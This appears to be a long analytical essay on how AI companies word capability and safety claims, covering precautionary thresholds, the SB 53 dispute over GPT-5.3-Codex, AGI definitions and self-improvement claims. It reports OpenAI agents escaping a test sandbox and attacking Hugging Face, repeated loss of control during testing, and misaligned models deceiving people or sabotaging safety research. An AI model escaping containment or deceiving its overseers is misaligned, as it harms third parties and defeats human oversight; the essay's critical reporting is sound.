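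OpenAI staff repeated the caveat in public. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause biological harm (Fortune, 2025). His colleague Keren Gu made the same point. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored its conversations and reasoning, and had experts review suspicious cases. In its public announcement, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, OpenAI called these its most comprehensive safeguards to date. Semafor left the doubt out of its headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), but wrote in the first sentence that the model "might" raise the risk.

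The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, defended OpenAI's approach. Its *Risky Business* recommends the approach as a model for other developers because OpenAI acted without waiting for definitive evidence of risk and published a detailed system card. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, also evaluated the model's biological abilities and tried to get past its safeguards, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

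*ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 analysis of the same system card, points out that OpenAI did not state whether it had put in place the security controls that its framework requires for a High model. It adds that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The analysis also calls OpenAI's rules on misalignment ambiguous. The critic could not tell which capabilities would oblige OpenAI to guard against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The main one seemed to be autonomy, which OpenAI did not appear to measure. AI Agent Index does list several tests of autonomy for the model, mostly programming and research tasks, so the complaint about the missing definition is fairer than the one about testing. Seven months later, this ambiguity was central to a legal dispute.

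The biological classification soon became routine. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* treated the company's main reasoning model as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". In February 2026, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* used one sentence to say that GPT-5.3-Codex was being treated the same way, "like other recent models".

For its biological evidence, the February card compares OpenAI's models with scientists on written questions about laboratory work. Every model beat the median expert's 22.1 percent on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, but scored below the median expert's 42 percent on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. None of the tests required carrying out an experiment. "We cannot rule it out" is a fair summary of this kind of evidence, because the results show that the models know a lot that would be useful in a laboratory, but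 not how much they would help a novice carry out experiments.

### Google's warnings below the threshold

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need. It assessed Gemini 3 Pro for CBRN information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation.

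Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added an earlier stage, the Tracked Capability Level. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model reaches this level when a risk has become significant but is still below the critical level, and Google then assesses and mitigates the risk in proportion. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, roughly the group Anthropic had in mind for ASL-3.

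Google's framework groups machine-learning research with misalignment, separately from misuse. It sets critical levels for research ability and a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its circumstances. The grouping is sensible because a model that does AI research works inside the company, where it has access that an outside criminal lacks.

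When Google gives an early warning that a model has reached a tracked level, it claims to know that the model is still below the critical level. Anthropic and OpenAI say only that they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold when they announce a precautionary activation. Google's claim is easier to check, because later tests could show that the model had already been above the critical level. But it depends on tests that can measure how far a model is from a threshold, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard such tests are to build.

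### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first "High" cyber classification

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

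OpenAI had studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each had required the same three skills. It chose one test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | Limitation that OpenAI acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional "capture the flag" puzzles | Covers isolated skills along scripted paths |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | Lacks the defences and clutter of a real network |
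| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | Covers only web applications |

OpenAI set a "canary threshold" on each of the three tests and regards passing all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It had ruled out High for its earlier models because each failed at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI had no harder test that could show whether the model was High, so it wrote that it could not rule out High.

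The step up from the previous model was small. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the puzzles. OpenAI had judged the older model to be below the threshold because it was not consistent enough, but on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the newer model scored 90 percent and the older one 87. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts per model, so the gap is about three attempts, which chance could easily produce. The small gap doesn't make OpenAI's decision wrong, since any threshold will separate some models that are nearly alike, but the new classification is poor evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

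The coverage left out much of this caution. Goldman (2026) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the model "raises unprecedented cybersecurity risks". Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Sam Altman said the model was the first to hit the High category. In the system card, OpenAI said only that it could not be certain the model had these capabilities.

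### What California's SB 53 demands

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they comply. Nolan explains that the law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and that penalties can run into millions of dollars.

An analysis for the California State Assembly described an early draft of SB 53 as a light-touch bill that set no particular standards for the frameworks. Legislators then narrowed the bill by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the annual revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. They kept protections for employees who report certain risks or breaches of the law. These protections matter because,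 without mandatory audits, an employee may be the only person able to tell that a published claim is false.

Under such a law, a company may be fined for breaking a strong promise, even though the law would have allowed it to write a weaker one. The wording of a framework therefore has legal consequences, and a dispute over wording arose within six weeks.

### The missing safeguards

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework provides for special safeguards against a misaligned model, which might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. According to the group, the model's High cyber classification required OpenAI to apply these safeguards before release, and OpenAI appeared not to have done so. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their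 own safety commitments* notes that OpenAI announced in the system card that it was activating the safeguards associated with High.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the system card, where it had explained that the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods.

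| Part of the rule | OpenAI | The Midas Project |
|---|---|---|
| If a model has High cyber capability | Necessary but not enough, and OpenAI treated it as met | Enough by itself |
| "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Also necessary, and not met | Not necessary, and OpenAI cannot prove that it was not met |
| then OpenAI must add safeguards against misalignment | No duty arose | The duty arose before release |

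The dispute is mainly about the middle part. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The July 2025 analysis of ChatGPT agent gives OpenAI some support, since its author had called the same rules ambiguous long before the dispute began. But it also weakens OpenAI's position, because the company had seven months to fix wording that a critic had publicly called unclear. In the Midas Project's view, OpenAI ought to have fixed any unclear wording before the launch.

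Even on OpenAI's reading, the second condition is hard to judge. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy" in substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But the company has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to assess this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In its system card, OpenAI promotes the new model for "long-running tasks" and credits it with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". OpenAI can answer that working for a long time on a programming task falls short of the autonomy it has in mind, but then it needs to specify what would qualify.

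OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, so it treated the model as having it. It also could not measure long-range autonomy definitively, but it assumed the model lacked that ability. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution with both, even its own reading of the rule would have required the safeguards. This criticism is stronger than the argument about grammar because it holds whichever reading of "in conjunction with" is right.

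OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the allegation since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it or change it openly, and be honest about it.

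### Safety claims before the FTC and a California court

Regulators took a broader interest in the companies' safety claims after OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack, because developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to the governor's emergency office, not to the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was unfinished.

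Officials have therefore turned to older laws against misleading the public. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas. The FTC uses such subpoenas to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they do not mean that it has found a violation.

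California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its AI agents had escaped, learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

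Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and a claim that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance. The state is seeking a court order, repayment of losses and $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The court has not yet tested the allegations. The suit concerns the attacks by OpenAI's agents, not the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

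The lawsuit challenges what OpenAI said about its safeguards, not what it said about its models' abilities. A court can examine logs and staffing to determine whether a promise of constant oversight was true, but it would be very hard to sue a company for writing that it couldn't rule something out. The state does use OpenAI's warnings as evidence against it, arguing that the attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and tested models "it knew to be dangerous".

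### How much "we cannot rule it out" tells a reader

The case for acting early rests on comparing the cost of safeguards with the expected cost of going without them. Suppose that safeguards cost *C*, that a disaster they would prevent costs *L*, and that *p* is the probability that the model is capable of causing it. The safeguards are worth having whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the disaster would cost a thousand times as much as the safeguards, the company should act as soon as *p* exceeds one in a thousand. As Barak argued, waiting for definitive evidence would be reckless.

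The same arithmetic shows why readers learn so little about the model from the announcement. A company that follows this rule will activate its safeguards whether the probability is 0.2 percent or 90 percent, and may use the same words in both cases. Readers who take "we cannot rule it out" to mean "probably" are inferring more than the company said.

Outsiders also have almost no way to prove such a statement wrong. If researchers later found that novices gained nothing from ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could correctly reply that it had only been cautious. Critics would have to prove that the company already had evidence placing the model clearly below the threshold, and the company would hold that evidence. The developer can correct itself, and Anthropic left room to do so by keeping open the option of removing the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4. But this gets harder as models improve, because once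 every new model passes the available tests, a company can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold. The phrase then describes the limits of the tests more than the model's abilities.

These objections apply to the wording, not to the safeguards. The safeguards use computing power and block some legitimate questions, and a company that only wanted attention could have got it with fewer drawbacks.

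Developers could keep the precaution and still tell the public more. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex was the most informative of the three announcements because it named the tests, explained their weaknesses and stated that earlier models had failed at least one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of AI companies' safety practices, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A company could also publish its estimate of the probability that a model has reached the threshold. A single estimate of 20 percent would prove little, whether or not the model turned out to have reached it. But if a company gave that figure for ten models and better tests later showed that eight had reached the threshold, readers would know that it had been understating the probability.

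## Executives' claims about general intelligence and early self-improvement

Anthropic and OpenAI named the relevant threshold when they announced precautionary activations. Executives make larger claims in blog posts, podcasts and press briefings, where they do not have to define their terms. In early 2025 they talked mostly about AGI. They moved on to superintelligence and then to self-improvement, and in 2026 several returned to AGI and said it had arrived.

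### Altman's changing use of "AGI"

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, "Reflections", that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This statement gave no date for building AGI. Altman added that the company was turning its attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Altman's phrase "traditionally understood" could refer to more than one definition. TIME explained the post using the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat (2025) used another OpenAI definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Software that did most office jobs more cheaply and reliably than people might meet the charter's definition without being smarter than a good scientist.

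Altman was less enthusiastic about the term in a Bloomberg interview published the same weekend. He called AGI "a very sloppy term" and preferred OpenAI's scale of five levels, each of which somebody would be willing to call AGI. PYMNTS's headline about the interview nevertheless made Altman appear to say that OpenAI's new model "passes AGI threshold". Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later, Altman told fans to lower their expectations after they had read hints from OpenAI's staff as a sign that the company already had AGI.

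At a conference held by the software company Snowflake that year, Altman said that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because even the same person often defines it differently. He argued that the steady yearly rate of progress mattered far more than whether somebody declared AGI achieved in 2026 or 2028 (AI Magazine, 2025). In August, just after the launch of GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Sun, *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*, 2025). He has also suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by" with surprisingly little effect on society (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*).

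Other people in the industry backed away from the word at the same time. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, links the change to GPT-5, which many people found a smaller step than expected. In April, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted AGI within three to five years, but by August he was urging the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman was avoiding the term to escape regulation while still building ever more powerful models. The disappointment over GPT-5 explains the timing at least as well as the motive Tegmark alleges. Altman's point that a graded scale is more informative than a yes or no is also reasonable. But OpenAI had a further, financial reason to be careful with the word.

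### What became of the Microsoft clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. In return, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. The board could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable product by declaring that the company had reached AGI.

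The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too loose to settle a dispute over billions of dollars, and OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a financial definition, which they did not publish. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents that OpenAI had given investors, that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019 onwards.

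A system could qualify as AGI under the charter but not under the reported contract, or the reverse. A program that only chooses advertisements, but does it well enough that it could earn $100 billion, would be AGI under the contract and a narrow tool under the charter. A system that outperforms people at most jobs would satisfy the charter, but if rivals copied it within months and prices fell to the cost of running it, it might never be able to earn the $100 billion.

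On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Less now depended on that decision, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. But Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not name the experts or define AGI for the purpose of their decision.

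The panel was the only arrangement under which outsiders would have checked a frontier developer's claim to have built AGI, and it lasted six months. In February 2026 the two companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On April 27 they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read this phrase as ending the clause. There is no public record of OpenAI asking the panel for a verdict.

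### Declarations that AGI has arrived

The most widely reported claim of early 2026 came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the frontier developers. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining AGI as AI that could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value, and asked Huang how soon that could happen. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the interview he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

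Kahn points out that few researchers would accept Fridman's test. Earlier that month, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed comparing AI with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social understanding, and reserving the term AGI for a system that at least matches the median person on all ten. In 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a scoring scheme based on what a well-educated adult can do, and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. That result is too old to reveal much about the models of late 2026, but it shows that someone claiming AGI can attach a number to the claim.

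In July, Altman went beyond claims about AGI and said that "we" were in the singularity. He meant a gradual change during which people stay in control and daily life feels normal, whereas the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word, meant an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that under Altman's definition, each new ability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived. Elon Musk agreed that it had begun. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed because the models that had just attacked Hugging Face were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

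OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and then, "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) explains the remark using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but Brockman's quoted remarks don't tie the claim to that definition or to a test that Astra had passed. The headline of *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) omits his hedges. The article also notes that the US government's review of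 new models is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

Three days later Huang wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted this as Huang's third such declaration. Huang did not mention the billion-dollar company this time. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips (an earlier version of the post, since deleted, said 300,000), and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive.

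| Where | What "AGI" meant | Who was to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board, under the 2019 deal with Microsoft |
| Contract with Microsoft, as reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | An expert panel, from October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Huang's interview, March 2026 | AI that can build a $1 billion company, even one that doesn't last | Huang |
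| Brockman's briefing, September 2026 | A "gray, fuzzy thing" | Brockman, and perhaps later observers |
| Huang's post, September 2026 | No definition given | Huang |

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have drawn up a much more demanding list of ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had GPT-5.6 move some playlists from iTunes to Spotify, which worked but took three hours of supervision. This result is not evidence about Astra, because the test didn't use it.

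Halperin also suggests looking at real interest rates, or rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher rates. As a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates, and a world growing at 10 percent a year would have real rates near 10 percent. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. Investors evidently do not expect explosive growth. They could be wrong, and a model could also match a well-educated adult at most tasks without causing such growth.

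### "The Gentle Singularity"

By contrast, executives at first played down self-improvement. Altman told the forecaster Nate Silver, for the 2024 book *On the Edge*, that AI that trains better AI was "really scary" and that OpenAI was not pursuing it. A forum post, *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement*, drew attention to the remark. By October 2025, OpenAI had publicly set a goal of building an automated research intern.

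Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns, and AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Several paragraphs later, Altman wrote that existing tools would help researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but said it was not "the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code".

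The explanation describes people doing research with AI tools, which is far from Good's machine that designs its own successor. Fortune's coverage (2025) made this distinction clear, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would have missed it.

Altman's only evidence was a remark that some scientists were already reporting that AI had doubled or tripled their productivity. He did not name the scientists or explain how they had measured this. He then considered in the essay what would happen if AI allowed a decade's worth of research in a year or in a month. Those speeds are 10 and 120 times the normal pace, and even a threefold gain for every scientist would be well short of a tenfold speedup.

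Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the essay from the opposite direction in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanking Altman for publishing it but objecting to its soothing tone because, in Mowshowitz's view, things will go badly by default. The essay will seem exaggerated to readers who doubt that a takeoff has started and complacent to those who believe it has.

### AlphaEvolve's percentages and Meta's sentence

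A month before Altman's essay, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) had described a system that made AI training measurably cheaper. AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs by imitating natural selection:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it.
2. Two of Google's Gemini models propose changes. The faster model produces many ideas and the stronger one produces fewer but better ones.
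3. The evaluator scores each new program, and AlphaEvolve stores the results in a database.
4. AlphaEvolve picks good programs from the database, shows them to the models as material for the next round, and repeats the process.

The method can work even when the models are wrong most of the time, as long as the evaluator scores their answers reliably. This limits it to problems where a computer can score an answer. People usually write the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the system's mathematical work.

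Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's programs had been scheduling work in Google's data centres for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another change sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23 percent and cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used piece of AI software, by up to 32.5 percent and simplified a circuit in a future Google chip.

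Alexander Novikov, a researcher on the project, gave both training figures to VentureBeat, and they are consistent. If the operation ran 1.23 times as fast, it took about 19 percent less time, so a total saving of 1 percent means it had accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time. A reader could easily be misled by the larger number.

Gemini models had thus helped speed up the training of Gemini models, a real but weak feedback loop. The next model became 1 percent quicker to train, which does not by itself make it better at finding the next reduction. Google would need about 69 successive reductions of that size to halve the training time. Google DeepMind didn't describe any of this as self-improvement in the 2025 announcement.

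Mark Zuckerberg opened *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta letter dated July 30, 2025, by claiming that the company had recently begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". The rest of the letter is about Meta's plans to give everyone a superintelligent personal assistant and doesn't mention self-improvement again.

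| | Google DeepMind, May 2025 | Zuckerberg, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | AlphaEvolve, built on two Gemini models | "Our AI systems" |
| What improved? | Data-centre scheduling, a chip circuit, parts of AI training | Not stated |
| By how much? | 0.7 percent of computing recovered, 1 percent less training time | "Slow for now" |
| What did people do? | Usually wrote the evaluator; chip designers checked the circuit | Not stated |
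| What can outsiders check? | The mathematical results | Nothing |

Outsiders can check less of Google's account than its precise figures might lead readers to think. They have no access to Google's data centres or training runs, so they cannot verify the 0.7 percent and 1 percent figures. The mathematical results are easier to check. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for that case, from 1969. Anyone who knows some algebra can check the method by working through it. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in 20 percent.

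Other researchers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one with public code that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This makes it more believable that such a method could find savings inside Google, but it doesn't confirm their size.

Zuckerberg's sentence would be true if a Meta model had suggested one change that made another model train 0.01 percent faster, or if a model had designed half of its successor. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from it about how far Meta had got, and calling the improvement "undeniable" adds nothing without evidence.

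Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* reported that Meta's researchers had seen systems improve themselves "without human input", which Zuckerberg had not claimed. Its headline also said that Meta would no longer release its most powerful systems to the public, whereas Zuckerberg had promised only to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) described superintelligence as a vague term.

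Meta could have named the kind of task and given a rough figure without revealing its methods. Google has the same rivals and still published percentages. However, Zuckerberg's letter was a statement of purpose, not a technical report, and a company may have good reason to hide its methods from rivals. Investors were probably another audience, since Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* reports that the letter appeared only hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call.

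### MiniMax and the spread of "self-evolution"

In 2026 companies began to promote their products with claims of self-improvement. The Chinese developer MiniMax released its M2.7 model in March under the slogan "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution". It called M2.7 "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution" and, unlike Zuckerberg, described what the model did.

Most of that work concerned the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. MiniMax had an internal version of M2.7 build a harness for its research teams. A researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with the model, which then looks up earlier work, launches the experiment, reads the logs and fixes errors, while people make the critical decisions. MiniMax estimated that the model handled 30 to 50 percent of this workflow. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen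 AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) reported that the figure applied to "certain" research scenarios. MiniMax did not say whether it was counting steps, hours or something else. If it meant hours, and the model did its part instantly, the team would work 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

In a second example, M2.7 ran for more than 100 rounds without human help. In each round it analyzed failed attempts at programming tasks, changed the scaffold's code, reran the tests, and kept or reversed the change. MiniMax reported a 30 percent improvement on its internal tests. It listed better settings for how the model chooses words, more specific working instructions, and a check that stops the model from getting stuck in loops. These are useful changes to the setup around the model, but they don't alter what it learned in training.

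The 30 percent is also hard to interpret. A score that starts at 50 would rise to 65 if MiniMax meant a relative gain and to 80 if it meant percentage points. A loop that keeps whatever raises the test score will also become partly fitted to those tests, so the fair measure is the gain on tasks the loop never used. MiniMax doesn't mention setting aside any such tasks.

MiniMax's public benchmark result is easier to check, because outsiders can get both the model and the competitions and repeat the experiment. The company entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions from a set published by OpenAI, with 24 hours for each of three trials. The model won medals in an average of 66.6 percent of them, level with Gemini 3.1 and behind Claude Opus 4.6, which won medals in 75.7 percent. The experiment tests whether M2.7 can do machine-learning work, but not how much it contributed to its own development.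 The Decoder's headline, *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, was suitably cautious.

Investors took up the idea too. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* explains why the venture firm co-led early funding for the start-up of that name at a $4.65 billion valuation. It argues that AI is code and AI can now write code, so a company can build a loop in which AI improves AI. Google's language also changed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, predicts breakthroughs from algorithms that "learn, evolve and optimize themselves". By then AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for designing Google's chips, and the post lists outside customers, including the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The post gives no new figure for Gemini's training, the one number that would show whether the 2025 loop had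 grown stronger. Google Cloud uses the original percentages to sell the product.

By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* keeps "recursive self-improvement" for the full process that Good described, and states, "We are not there yet."

### Elastic words and testable forecasts

Critics of these announcements say companies stretch their terms to fit whatever they have just built, and the record on AGI supports them. Huang accepted one definition of AGI in March and gave none in September. Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the AGI era but declined to say that the company had formally reached AGI. The timing also suggests that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may have influenced how its executives used the term. While a contract clause meant the term could affect Microsoft's rights and OpenAI's payments, Altman described AGI as something the company knew how to build, or as a sloppy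 term. Brockman announced the AGI era to reporters four months after the clause ended, and mentioned its absence when asked. However, Astra was also much stronger than any model OpenAI had in 2025, so the contract change may not explain the change in tone.

Executives can fairly talk about progress even though scholars don't agree on a definition of general intelligence, since waiting for agreement would mean saying nothing while the technology changed quickly. But they should still state the definition they are using, which takes one sentence, as Fridman demonstrated.

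The complaint about missing evidence applies to only some of the claims about self-improvement. Early signs are worth reporting even when they are small, because outsiders otherwise learn of them late or never. Google DeepMind did this well with AlphaEvolve, reporting a modest saving of 1 percent without overstating it. Zuckerberg's sentence gave the public a reason to ask Meta questions but did not answer them.

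The executives' best defence is that several of their forecasts that people dismissed as hype came true. In January 2025 Altman expected that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and companies were soon using agents to write software. In June he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and in August he predicted breakthroughs in areas such as mathematics within two years. By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had helped to solve several of the mathematical problems left by Paul Erdős, and the mathematician Terence Tao credited such tools with giving the field "very useful new capabilities".

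Even so, the June forecast was easy to meet on a generous reading of "novel insights", since AlphaEvolve had improved on the best known solutions to about ten open problems a month earlier. Altman had also suggested in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, but in August 2025 he acknowledged that GPT-5 could not yet learn continuously. The forecasts that held up best named something observable, such as agents at work or new mathematics. Altman's forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world is still open, and it does not specify which tasks or how reliably the robots would do them.

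## Anthropic's report "When AI builds itself"

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an unusually detailed account of how far its own AI was building AI. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company. The report includes charts, sample sizes and eight footnotes, far more detail than the one sentence Zuckerberg offered on the subject in 2025.

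"When AI builds itself" claims that Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to its model Claude, and that this speeds up the company's work. It argues that this trend, if it continues far enough and with enough computing power, leads to a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, which it calls recursive self-improvement. The report says "We are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

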